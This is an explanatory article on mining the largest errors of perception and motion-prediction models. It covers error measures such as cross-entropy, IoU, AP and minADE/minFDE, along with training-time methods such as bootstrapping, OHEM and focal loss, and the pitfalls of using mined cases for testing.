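# Finding the Failures of Vision and Driving Models by Mining Their Largest Errors

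## What is error-based hard-example mining?

Error-based hard-example mining is a method for finding where a machine-learning model fails. An engineer runs a trained model on labelled data (inputs paired with their correct outputs) that was not used in training. A program computes an error for each input, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct one, and sorts the inputs from the largest error to the smallest. The engineer then inspects the inputs at the top of the list, say the worst 5 percent. These form the mined set, and each is a hard example, meaning an input on which this model has a large error by this measure. Another model or measure would put other inputs at the top.

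The method is simple enough for coursework. Students working through Calvin University's *Classifier Diagnostics* plot the 12 largest losses in a set of images. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, wrote in October 2020 that anyone who sorts a dataset by loss is "guaranteed to find something unexpected, strange and helpful". Argilla's *Clean labels using your model's loss*, a tutorial for a data-labelling tool, opens with his remark. Most of the difficulty lies in determining whether what they find is a weakness of the model.

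### Models, labels and held-out data

Perception models turn sensor data into a description of what is present. A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "cyclist". A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so that road, pavement and pedestrian become separate regions.

Prediction models take the positions of road users that perception models have estimated over the last few seconds, usually with a map, and predict the paths those road users will follow next. In the Argoverse 2 motion dataset (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which was drawn from a self-driving fleet, a model receives 5 seconds of motion and must predict the next 6. A planner is similar but outputs the path that the vehicle itself should take, and testers often score it against the path that a human driver took in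 the same place.

An input's label is the correct output attached to it. For images, people usually supply the labels by naming objects or drawing boxes. For motion, the labels take little human effort because they come from the recording, which already shows what a cyclist did over the next 6 seconds. However, Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the software that tracked the road users made mistakes, which become mistakes in the labels.

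Held-out data are labelled data that the developers don't use for training. A large network can partly memorise its training examples, so its errors on them understate its errors on new ones. Wilson and colleagues randomly split their 250,000 scenarios into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation (checking a model during development) and 10 percent for the final test.

### Measures of error

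Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Sorting images from highest to lowest loss therefore puts first the images on which the model was confident of something other than the label.

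For boxes and regions, the basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the predicted box has the same size and shape as the labelled box but is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is 0.5, the usual threshold for counting a detection as correct.

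Average precision (AP) builds on that threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how it is computed. The detector runs over all test images and returns boxes with confidence scores. The tester picks a minimum confidence, discards the boxes below it, and computes precision (the share of remaining boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found). Repeating this for every minimum confidence gives a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under it, between 0 and 1. Testers compute AP for each class and take the mean, often called mAP. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, they also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The largest version of the detector in *GTR* (2026) reaches 0.594 on that stricter measure, the best of the real-time detectors in the paper's comparison.

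AP measures a detector's performance on a whole dataset, since it comes from ranking all the boxes together. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that AP is meant for comparing algorithms and gives rather little information about how well a particular configuration performs. To sort images, an engineer needs an error computed for each image, such as the number of pedestrians the detector missed.

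Paths have such an error from the start. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over the path. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the end of the path. With p̂ₜ for the predicted position at time step t, pₜ for the true one and T for the number of steps,

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖.

If a prediction is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 3.

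A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so many models output several paths, often five or six, and testers score only the best of them. The resulting errors, minADE and minFDE, are the smallest ADE and the smallest FDE in the set. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists them among the field's common measures, along with the miss rate, the share of cases in which every predicted path ends more than 2 metres from the true endpoint. These measures are generous because testers pick the best path using the actual outcome, which is not yet available to a car on the road.

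In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) applied the four steps to a planner for robots that move among pedestrians. They trained it on about 500 hours of street-walking video from 30 cities, labeling each sample with the path that the person with the camera walked over the next five seconds. They set aside 287,820 samples for mining, computed ADE and FDE for each, and kept the worst 3 percent by each measure. Together the two lists covered 4.92 percent of the samples, so only about 1.1 percent were on both. That is little more than a third of each list, even though ADE and FDE are closely related. The mined set still held some 14,000 samples, too many to view one at a time, so the team grouped them by what was in the scene and how the walker moved. One group contained scenes in which the walker stopped in a dense crowd, and others contained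 encounters with scooters or cyclists.

### Why an average is not enough

Developers normally compare models by their average error. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 paths, and 950 are wrong by 0.3 metres and 50 by 6 metres. The mean error is 0.585 metres. A new version is wrong by 0.2 metres on the same 950 paths and by 7 metres on the other 50. The mean error falls to 0.54 metres, even though the largest errors have grown.

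This happens because the mean weights each kind of case by its frequency. Xia and colleagues calculate the average error by multiplying the model's error in each kind of situation by how often that situation occurs, then adding the results. In the invented example, reducing the error by 0.1 metres on 95 percent of the paths lowers the mean by 0.095 metres, while adding a metre of error on the other 5 percent raises it by only 0.05 metres. If the bad cases made up one path in a thousand, an extra metre of error on them would raise the mean by a millimetre.

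Driving data are lopsided in this way. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, note that vehicles mostly drive straight at constant speed. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, found a similar imbalance in a standard pedestrian dataset, where simple extrapolation predicts the large majority of paths well. They concluded that promising average errors hide how much easy cases dominate the data.

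One remedy is to report the largest errors separately. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) defines the top-K% error as the mean over the worst K percent of a model's own errors. The top-5% error rises from 6 metres for the first invented model to 7 metres for the second.

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, made this comparison for five prediction models on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Looking six seconds ahead, the models had average minFDEs between 2.4 and 2.6 metres, close enough to seem interchangeable. On each model's own worst 1 percent of cases the figure lay between 17 and 22 metres. Some gap is inevitable, because the worst cases are by construction worse than the average. The change in order is more informative. The model with the lowest average minADE, at 1.15 metres, had a minADE of 7.84 metres on its worst 1 percent, and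 two models with slightly higher averages did better there, at 6.84 and 7.55. (The best of them in the tail was the team's own.)

Training a model further on hard examples can reduce its error on hard cases while raising its average error. After Xia and colleagues did this with their planner, its average displacement error (ADE) on a fixed set of hard test samples fell from 0.286 to 0.230 metres, but its ADE over the whole test set rose from 0.094 to 0.121 metres. Reporting only one of these results would have hidden either the improvement or the decline.

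### From a large error to a weakness

A tail average shows that a model does badly somewhere. Mining is supposed to show where, and why anyone should care. That conclusion rests on a chain of four premises:

1. The model's error on this input is large.
2. So the input is hard, in the sense that the difficulty lies in the scene itself.
3. So the model has a weakness on inputs of this kind.
4. So fixing the weakness is worthwhile.

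The sorted list establishes only that the error is large. Everything after that is inference, and it can fail in several ways.

A wrong label can produce a large error on an easy input. In Rubrix's *Clean labels using your model loss*, the 100 news texts with the highest loss were all mislabelled. An unpredictable event, such as a pedestrian turning back for a dropped glove, also produces a large error, but it reveals no weakness in the model because nothing in the preceding seconds distinguished that pedestrian from one who walks on. Some large errors come from a quirk of one model, on scenes that another model handles well. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked scenes by ADE for two leading planners and found that the worst 10 percent for each overlapped by 56.2 percent. Other errors are harmless and may not be worth fixing, such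 as the ADE of a planner that passes a parked van on a different but equally safe line.

A small error can also be dangerous. Sun and colleagues checked whether each planned path added a danger that the human driver's path did not have. Of the three planners they tested on 151 difficult scenes, the one with the lowest ADE (2.44 metres) added a danger most often, in 65 percent of scenes, while the one with the highest ADE (2.62 metres) did so in 51 percent. The differences in ADE were small, but ranking the planners by ADE would have reversed their order of safety.

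When the chain does hold, the method can be quick and useful. *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles* (Alavian, Cui and Wang, 2022) describes its use at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Overall metrics showed that a planner had many front collisions in evaluation, but not why. The engineers sorted the scenes by the number of frames with a front collision and noticed that in many of the worst, the planner failed to stop behind a vehicle ahead. They guessed that the training data held too few examples of stopping behind another car, added more, and retrained. Front collisions fell to about a third of their previous level. This is the company's own account, and it gives no collision counts and no comparison with adding the same number of randomly chosen scenes, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of scenes. Still, the engineers used a list of errors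 to guess a cause, and their guess survived a test.

### Mining and adversarial search

The word "mining" has other, related uses. Some developers mine hard examples during training so that the model trains more on them. Makers of driving datasets also use the word for searching their logs by rule for lane changes or crowded junctions. These searches don't require a model's errors.

Adversarial search has a similar aim to mining, but it alters inputs or generates new ones to make the model fail, rather than selecting from recorded data. It may adjust the pixels of a photograph until a classifier mislabels it, or move a simulated pedestrian until a planner's vehicle hits it. *Targeted Hard Sample Synthesis Based on Estimated Pose and Occlusion Error* (2024) describes a version in which a second network learns, in a feedback loop with the model, to generate realistic inputs that the model gets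 wrong.

A mined example is a real event that a sensor recorded, and its share of the recordings gives at least a rough idea of how often such events occur, whereas an adversarial example may be something no car will ever encounter. However, mining cannot find a failure that nobody has recorded, and the most serious events are the most likely to be missing. Makansi and colleagues point out that the datasets they used contain no fatal collisions.

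Some developers combine error mining with data generation. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) uses a trained prediction model's errors to identify hard cases, then uses a generative model to produce new traffic scenarios like them. The prediction model's minimum average displacement error (minADE) averaged 0.374 metres overall but 7.38 metres on the hardest 1 percent of cases, so the recordings offered few examples of the cases where the model most needed them.

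## How does mining hard examples for training differ from mining them for testing?

Mining for training and mining for testing both begin by finding the inputs on which a model does worst. A developer mining for training then trains the model on those inputs and measures whether it improves, while one mining for testing studies the inputs themselves. Mining for training goes back at least to the face detectors of the mid-1990s.

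### Bootstrapping

Face detectors of that period slid a small window across an image, at every position and at several scales, and a classifier decided whether each window contained a face. *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection* (Sung and Poggio, 1994) used windows of 19 by 19 pixels. Examples of faces could be collected from mugshot databases. Non-faces were harder to choose because almost any square patch of a photograph is one, and a few photographs contain more patches than a computer of 1994 could store or train on.

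Their solution, which they called a "boot-strap" strategy, lets the detector's own false alarms decide which patches to keep:

1. Start with a small set of non-face patches.
2. Train the classifier on the faces and the current non-faces.
3. Run the detector on random images, collect the patches that it wrongly reports as faces, and add them to the non-faces.
4. Return to step 2.

The final training set held 4,150 faces and 43,166 non-faces. On 301 new mugshots, the detector found 96.3 percent of the faces and raised three false alarms. On 23 more varied images, some of them low-quality newspaper scans, it found 79.9 percent of 149 faces and raised five false alarms. Sung and Poggio didn't compare their mined non-faces with randomly chosen ones, so we can't tell from these results how much bootstrapping contributed.

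They noticed a side effect when they replaced their neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new patch the label of the most similar stored one. The detection rate on the mugshots fell to 65.1 percent. They attributed this to the ten-to-one ratio of non-faces to faces, which made a borderline face likely to lie closer to some non-face than to any face. Mining gives a training set artificial proportions, which affect some models more than others.

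Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same loop for a detector built entirely from neural networks. They liked it because nobody had to pick non-faces by hand.

### Hard-negative mining

Later researchers called the procedure hard-negative mining, where a negative is a region that contains no object of the wanted class. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues justified it mathematically in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models* (2010). Their detector matches a coarse template to a whole object and finer templates to its parts, such as a person's head and shoulders. A single image can yield about 100,000 negatives.

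The detector's classifier is a form of support vector machine (SVM), which learns to score positives above +1 and negatives below −1. With y = +1 or −1 for the label and f(x) for the score, the loss on one example is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

Felzenszwalb and colleagues call an example hard if its loss is above zero, which includes some examples that the model gets right. For instance, the classifier correctly rejects a negative that scores −0.3, but the example still has a loss of 0.7 because it lies too close to the boundary. A negative that scores −1.5 is far enough away to have zero loss.

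Their algorithm keeps a small cache of examples. It trains the model fully on the cache, removes easy examples, adds hard ones from the complete training set, and repeats. It stops when no hard example remains outside the cache. They proved that it always stops, and that the resulting model is the one that training on the complete set would have produced. The reason is short. At that point every example outside the cache has zero loss, so the model's total loss on the complete set equals its total on the cache. Any other model does worse on the cache, and the examples outside it can only add to that model's total, since a loss is never negative. (The proof applies while the positions of the parts in the positive examples stay fixed, and the full training procedure alternates between adjusting those positions and adjusting the templates.)

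So for this kind of model, leaving out the easy examples doesn't make the trained model worse. This guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks, because their usual loss never quite reaches zero and their training may not arrive at a single best model.

### Online hard example mining

Bootstrapping is also hard to use with deep networks, because it freezes the model while it searches for mistakes and then trains the model on what it found. A deep network learns through hundreds of thousands of small updates, each from a few images, and stopping to search hundreds of images would slow training badly. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, observed that two images already contain plenty of examples to choose from. The detector they used, Fast R-CNN, receives about 2,000 candidate regions per image from a separate program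 and classifies each as an object or as background.

Their method, usually shortened to OHEM, does the following at every update:

1. Run the current network on all the regions of two images and compute the loss of each region.
2. Sort the regions of each image by loss.
3. Take the region with the highest loss, discard any others that overlap it with an IoU above 0.7, and continue down the list until 64 regions remain for that image.
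4. Update the network using only those 128 regions.

Step 3 prevents one difficult object from filling the list with near-copies. The method also made two hand-set rules unnecessary. One fixed the ratio of objects to background at one to three, and the other took background only from regions that slightly overlapped an object, on the guess that those were the confusing ones.

On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, mean AP rose from 0.672 to 0.699. It rose from 0.657 to 0.698 on the 2012 edition and, under a stricter measure, from 0.197 to 0.226 on COCO. Each update took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

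Shrivastava and colleagues got more than half of the improvement without selecting hard regions. They trained on all the regions, with a suitably higher learning rate, and reached 0.687 on VOC 2007.

### Focal loss

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) keeps every example and changes how much each one counts. It deals with one-stage detectors, which skip the region-proposal step and directly classify some 100,000 candidate boxes per image. Almost all of these boxes are easy background. Each has a small loss, but the sum of these losses can outweigh the loss from the few boxes that contain objects.

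The focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy, −log(p), by a weight that shrinks as p, the probability that the model gives to the correct class, grows:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ · log(p).

The number γ sets how quickly the weight falls. At γ = 0 the focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. With that value, an easy and a hard example compare as follows:

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Weight (1 − p)² | Focal loss |
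|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (easy) | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| 0.1 (hard) | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

The hard example's loss is about 22 times the easy one's under cross-entropy and about 1,770 times under the focal loss. If an image has 100,000 easy boxes and 100 hard ones with these probabilities, the easy boxes contribute 98 percent of the total cross-entropy but only 36 percent of the total focal loss.

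In experiments on COCO, the focal loss gave an AP of 0.360. The best of nine OHEM settings on the same network gave 0.328 and the worst gave 0.240, so explicit mining was also sensitive to its settings. This is consistent with the result of Shrivastava and colleagues, who compared OHEM with ordinary sampling and with an unweighted loss, on a detector that had already discarded most of the background.

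Raising γ puts more emphasis on hard examples, but this didn't always help. With a smaller network, AP rose from 0.311 at γ = 0 to 0.340 at γ = 2, then fell to 0.322 at γ = 5.

Lin and colleagues also point out that the focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with very large errors because they may be outliers. The focal loss barely reduces the loss on those examples. If a box has the wrong label and a good model gives that label a probability of 0.01, the box keeps 98 percent of its cross-entropy. The method therefore relies on most large errors in the training set coming from real difficulty rather than wrong labels.

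### FaceNet and the hardest examples

In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) at Google trained a network to turn a photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that locates the face as a point in space. The goal was to place photographs of the same person close together and those of different people far apart.

The network learns from triplets. Each contains an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else). Writing d⁺ for the squared distance from anchor to positive and d⁻ for that from anchor to negative, the loss is

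max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + α),

where α is a margin, set to 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin. Most random triplets meet that condition and contribute nothing to training, so Schroff and colleagues had to look for hard ones. The obvious choice was the hardest negative, the stranger whose photograph lies closest to the anchor.

One of the team's two reasons for not simply taking the hardest cases was that, over the whole training set, "mislabelled and poorly imaged faces would dominate the hard positives and negatives." If a photograph of Anna is filed under Maria's name, the network will place it very close to Anna's other photographs, and the search will return it as a very hard negative for Anna. The better the network becomes at recognising Anna, the harder this example will look. The team therefore searched only within batches of about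 1,800 photographs. For positives, they used every matching pair in the batch instead of the hardest, and found this more stable, although they ran no side-by-side comparison.

The other reason was that training could collapse early on, with the network giving every face the same embedding. Collapsing lowers the loss when the hardest negative is closer than the positive. If d⁺ is 0.8 and d⁻ is 0.5, the loss is 0.5, but mapping all faces to one point makes both distances zero and reduces the loss to 0.2. To mitigate this, Schroff and colleagues chose "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther away than the positive but still within the margin. If d⁻ is 0.9, the loss is 0.1, and collapsing would raise it to 0.2.

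Later work suggests that the collapse depends on the training set-up. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) predicts collapse when a batch holds far more examples than the embedding has dimensions. With 128 dimensions, FaceNet failed using batches of thousands and another team succeeded using batches of 72. Both results fit the prediction, but two cases are weak evidence. In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020), Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues derived why the hardest negatives make training fail and changed the loss so that a network could learn from them. They argue that these examples are worth learning from because they are exactly the cases in which the network's distances don't reflect which images are alike.

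However, a better loss doesn't fix wrong labels. *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning* (2015) also avoids the hardest triplets, on the grounds that fitting noisy data ruins overall performance. These teams were training models, but testers face the same problem when they look at the largest errors, some of which may come from wrong labels.

### What testing requires

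A hard example is useful for training if correcting the model on it also improves the model elsewhere, even if nobody knows why it was hard. In the VOC 2007 experiment, OHEM raised AP for bottles by 0.087 and for television monitors by 0.078, but lowered it for aeroplanes by 0.034 and for sofas by 0.025. Shrivastava and colleagues called it an open question why some classes gained most, but they still had a better detector. Testers, however, mine hard examples to answer that kind of question.

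Bad picks also do less harm in training than in testing. The VOC 2007 experiment picks 128 regions in each of 80,000 updates, or about 10 million in all, so no single pick matters much. Mislabelled regions can still do harm, because their loss stays high and they are chosen again whenever their images return. Even so, the developer can judge the whole procedure by the final model's accuracy.

A tester draws conclusions from far fewer cases than training uses, and each one has to be labeled correctly. When FaceNet was evaluated on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, it was scored as wrongly rejecting 13 matching pairs. Schroff and colleagues checked all 13 and found that five were mislabeled. Anyone studying those pairs for weaknesses in the network without checking the labels would have spent more than a third of the effort on faults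 it didn't have.

Finally, mining for training uses the training set, or new data about to be added to it, while mining for testing needs held-out data. Sung and Poggio's classifier reached zero error on its 47,316 training patches, so mining those patches would have found no errors, yet the detector missed a fifth of the faces in the more varied test images.

### Spoiling a test set

Developers naturally want to train on the failures that testing reveals, but the same test then no longer measures how often the model fails on new data. Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 test images. An engineer adds those 100 to the training set, and the retrained detector memorises them without learning anything general. It now passes on all 1,000 test images but still fails on one new image in ten.

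Removing the 100 images from the test doesn't help, because the detector already handled the remaining 900 and still gets a perfect score. The engineer needs new images, chosen without regard to how the model does on them. A milder version of the problem arises when a team repeatedly adjusts its model after studying the same test failures. Even if no test image enters the training set, the team will gradually fit the model to that test.

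The usual protection is to keep separate data for each purpose. Lin and colleagues compared settings on 5,000 labelled COCO images and reported their main results on another set, whose labels the organisers keep secret. Researchers submit their outputs to a server and receive a score. Such a set is nearly impossible to mine, because nobody outside can compute the error on each image. A team that wants to study failures therefore needs a third set, with labels it can see.

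Training on a test set is legitimate as long as the set is no longer used for testing. In some runs, Shrivastava and colleagues added the VOC 2007 test images to their training data, and they reported results from those runs only on the 2012 test.

What counts as new data also matters. Schroff and colleagues held out about a million photographs of people who did not appear in the training set. A random split of the photographs would have put many of the same people in both sets and made the test too easy. Driving recordings carry a similar risk, since frames taken a moment apart are almost identical.

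### What recent detectors use

Several detectors published in 2025 and 2026 control what the network learns through the loss and label assignment, without explicitly searching for hard regions. Label assignment is the rule that determines which predictions are matched to which object during training. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) divides these rules into one-to-many, which assign several predictions to each object, and one-to-one, which assign a single prediction. Detectors descended from DETR, a design that outputs a fixed number of predictions per image, use one-to-one matching. *MDS-DETR* (2026) explains that an algorithm finds the best overall pairing of predictions with labelled objects, and training treats every unpaired prediction as background.

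Background therefore still outnumbers objects, and detectors still use the focal loss. The tracking system in *From Detection to Association* (2025) trains its detector with γ = 2, the value Lin and colleagues recommended eight years earlier. *Integrating Diverse Assignment Strategies into DETRs* (2026) keeps the focal loss only for background. For predictions matched to an object, the target is a match-quality score, such as the IoU between the predicted and labelled boxes, so the detector isn't trained to give a badly placed box full confidence.

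Errors can also come from how training assigns predictions to objects. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* points out that one-to-one matching must give every object a prediction, even when none fits, and so can train the network to treat a piece of background as an object. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite fault in earlier versions of YOLO, a widely used family of real-time detectors. Those versions place candidate points on a grid and assign to an object only the points inside its box. If a very small object contains no grid point, the network gets no signal to find it. YOLO26 gives every small object at least one candidate.

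That fault would be hard to find by sorting training images by loss. An object with no assigned prediction adds nothing to the loss when the detector misses it, so an image full of missed distant pedestrians could rank near the bottom, although a tester who ranked images by the number of missed objects would put it at the top.

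## How are errors scored and ranked?

Before ranking errors, a tester decides what counts as one entry in the list, how to measure its error, and how many entries to keep.

### The unit of ranking

A classifier gives one output per image, so a tester can rank images directly by cross-entropy. A segmentation model has a cross-entropy at every pixel, but a single pixel's score isn't useful to an engineer, so testers average over an image or over a region that the model got wrong. A detector's errors are better scored per object than per image, because it can find one pedestrian and miss another in the same image. For prediction models, testers can rank individual road users' tracks (their recorded positions over time) or whole scenarios (short recordings of everyone near the car).

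Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting*, the guide to the Argoverse 2 motion data, sorts tracks into four categories. Each scenario has one focal track, the main one to predict, and may have other scored tracks. The remaining tracks provide context or are fragments, some with only a few observations. A tester who ranks tracks by error should leave out the fragments, because a large error on one may only reflect poor tracking.

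Scoring a whole scenario can reveal failures that are missed when each track is scored separately. Ettinger and colleagues score some scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset jointly. The model outputs several possible futures, each with a path for every scored road user, and the tester must pick one future for all of them. Suppose a model outputs two futures for cars A and B at a junction. In one, A's endpoint is exact and B's is 8 metres off, and in the other the errors are swapped. Each car has a minFDE of zero when scored separately, but the joint minFDE is 4 metres, the average of 0 and 8, because neither future is accurate for both cars.

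### Matching predictions to labels

A detector's output doesn't link its boxes to the labelled objects, so a program must pair them before it can count errors. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, describe the usual rule. A detection can match a labelled object if it has the same class and an overlap (IoU) above a threshold, normally 0.5. If several detections qualify for the same object, only the one with the greatest overlap counts as correct, and the others count as false alarms. An object without a match counts as a miss.

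Under this rule, one fault often produces two errors. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 30 pixels wide and the detector draws a box of the right size 9 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 0.54 and the program records no error. If the box is 12 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 0.43, and the program records both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian. When a detector calls a van a truck, the program also records two errors, a false truck and a missed van. A tester who counts errors per image should count such a pair once.

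Prediction models usually avoid this step because each track in the dataset has an identifier. But if the tracking software swaps the identifiers of two pedestrians as they pass each other, both recorded paths are wrong, and two good predictions can get large errors.

### Scoring a detector's errors

The simplest score for an image is a weighted count,

E = M + w·F,

where M is the number of missed objects, F the number of false alarms, and w the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss. The tester must also fix a minimum confidence. At a minimum of 0.5, a pedestrian detected with confidence 0.49 counts as missed, exactly like one that the detector gave no sign of seeing.

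A loss preserves such differences. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, computed one for each box from a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them and refines their boxes. Each stage has a classification loss and a box loss, and the score is the sum of all four:

L = (L_class + L_box) for stage 1 + (L_class + L_box) for stage 2.

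The classification losses are cross-entropies, and the box losses are smooth L1 losses. In the usual form of smooth L1, a coordinate that is off by d has a loss of d²/2 if |d| is below 1, and |d| − ½ otherwise.

A missed object is hard to score this way, because there may be no predicted box near it. Schubert and colleagues solved this by adding every labelled box to the regions that the second stage examines, so that each label received a loss. They were looking for mistakes in the labels, and noticed that the most common one in COCO and PASCAL VOC was an unlabelled object. Yet the 200 highest losses on VOC included none of these, because labelled objects that the detector classified as background had higher losses. The team then ranked only the boxes that had an IoU below 0.3 with every label, and the top 200 contained 175 unlabelled objects.

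The loss was the same in both rankings. The typical size of the loss differs between kinds of error, so a single list can completely hide a common kind. A tester can avoid this by making a separate list for each kind.

### The TIDE toolbox

TIDE is a program that divides a detector's errors into six types and estimates how much each type lowers its AP. It needs only the detector's output and the labels. For each type, the program simulates a fix, recomputes AP, and reports the gain:

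ΔAP = AP after the fix − original AP.

Bolya and colleagues applied it to Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on COCO. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its AP was 0.617.

| Error type | What the detector did | Simulated fix | Gain in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Wrong class, IoU of at least 0.5 | Correct the class | 0.033 |
| Localization | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box onto the label | 0.062 |
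| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the detection | 0.012 |
| Duplicate | Second detection of an object already matched | Delete the detection | 0.002 |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | Delete the detection | 0.041 |
| Missed | No detection, and no classification or localization error to explain it | Remove the object from the count | 0.070 |

TIDE pairs a misplaced box with the object it failed to match, so the localization fix removes the false alarm and the miss together.

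The six gains add up to 0.220, but a perfect score would require a gain of 0.383. AP depends on precision and recall together, so fixing several types at once usually helps more than the separate gains suggest. An older analysis tool for COCO makes the gains add up to the full amount by fixing one type after another. Bolya and colleagues showed that this exaggerates the importance of the types fixed late. The COCO tool fixes background errors second to last, and when they moved that step earlier, the apparent importance of background errors fell sharply. TIDE therefore fixes each type separately, starting from the original output.

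The result still depends on the IoU threshold. For the same detections, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the gain from fixing localization from 0.062 to 0.551 and reduces the gain from fixing missed objects from 0.070 to 0.049. The stricter threshold would mislead a team that cares whether the car detects a pedestrian at all.

TIDE gives error totals for a dataset and doesn't rank images, but a tester can use the totals to decide which type of error to list first. It can also limit a fix to objects of one size. Two detectors, HTC and TridentNet, had the same overall classification and localization errors, but TridentNet did better on medium-sized objects and HTC on large ones. *TIVE* (2022) offers a similar analysis for models that outline and follow objects through a video.

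The error types are named for what is wrong with the output, not for what caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced missed objects through the inner stages of detectors and found that TIDE's localization errors came mainly from the classification part. An engineer who sees a high localization total and improves the box-drawing part could therefore be working on the wrong component.

### From objects to images

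People inspect images, so testers often combine the errors of all the objects in an image into one number. The usual choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. They can order the same images quite differently:

| Image | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 objects, each with loss 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 object with loss 3 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 74 objects with loss 0.05 and 1 with loss 3 | 6.7 | 0.09 | 3.0 |

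The sum ranks the first image highest, although the detector did reasonably well on everything in it. The mean ranks the second image highest and the third lowest, even though the third contains an equally bad error. Scenes as crowded as the third are normal in driving data; Wilson and colleagues report an average of 75 labelled objects per lidar scan in Argoverse 2. The maximum reflects the bad object in both images, but it is the same for an image with one such error as for an image with ten.

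Researchers in active learning, who choose which unlabelled images to have annotated next, face the same problem with uncertainty scores. *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2022) compared the three rules. The sum selected images with many boxes, while the mean selected images with fewer boxes than random choice did. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020) warns that a single outlier can determine the maximum. But in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling* (2021), the maximum worked better than the average. That method first rescaled the box and class scores by their means and standard deviations, because the score with the wider range would otherwise dominate. These experiments judged the rules by how much the chosen images improved training, so they don't show which rule is best for diagnosing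 failures.

*Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2018) gives images without detections a score of zero, which is reasonable when the score measures uncertainty. If a tester scored errors the same way, an image in which the detector missed every pedestrian would go to the bottom of the list. It is safest to rank individual objects and open the full image only to inspect them.

### Scoring predicted paths

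With p̂_T⁽ᵏ⁾ for the endpoint of the k-th predicted path, p_T for the true endpoint, and q for the probability that the model gave to the path with the closest endpoint, the common measures are

minFDE = minₖ ‖p̂_T⁽ᵏ⁾ − p_T‖,

miss = 1 if minFDE > 2 m, and 0 otherwise,

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − q)².

Each case has a miss score of 0 or 1, so the score can divide the cases into two groups but can't rank them within a group.

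Brier-minFDE, the main measure for Argoverse 2, adds a penalty when the model gave its best path a low probability. If that path ends 1 metre from the truth, the score is 1.01 at a probability of 0.9 and 1.81 at a probability of 0.1. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it barely affects the top of a list where errors run to 10 metres or more. In *TENET*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) ranked whole scenarios by this measure to choose extra training data. They describe the penalty as a multiplier, but their results fit only addition, because their Brier-minFDE (1.90) was higher than their minFDE (1.38), and multiplying by a number no greater than 1 could not have raised the score.

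There are two versions of minADE. Ettinger and colleagues take the path with the smallest average error. *LANet* (2025) explains that testers for Argoverse 2 instead take the path whose endpoint is closest to the true one and report that path's average error. If one path has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 4 metres, and another has an ADE of 2 metres and an FDE of 3 metres, the first version gives 1 metre and the second gives 2 metres.

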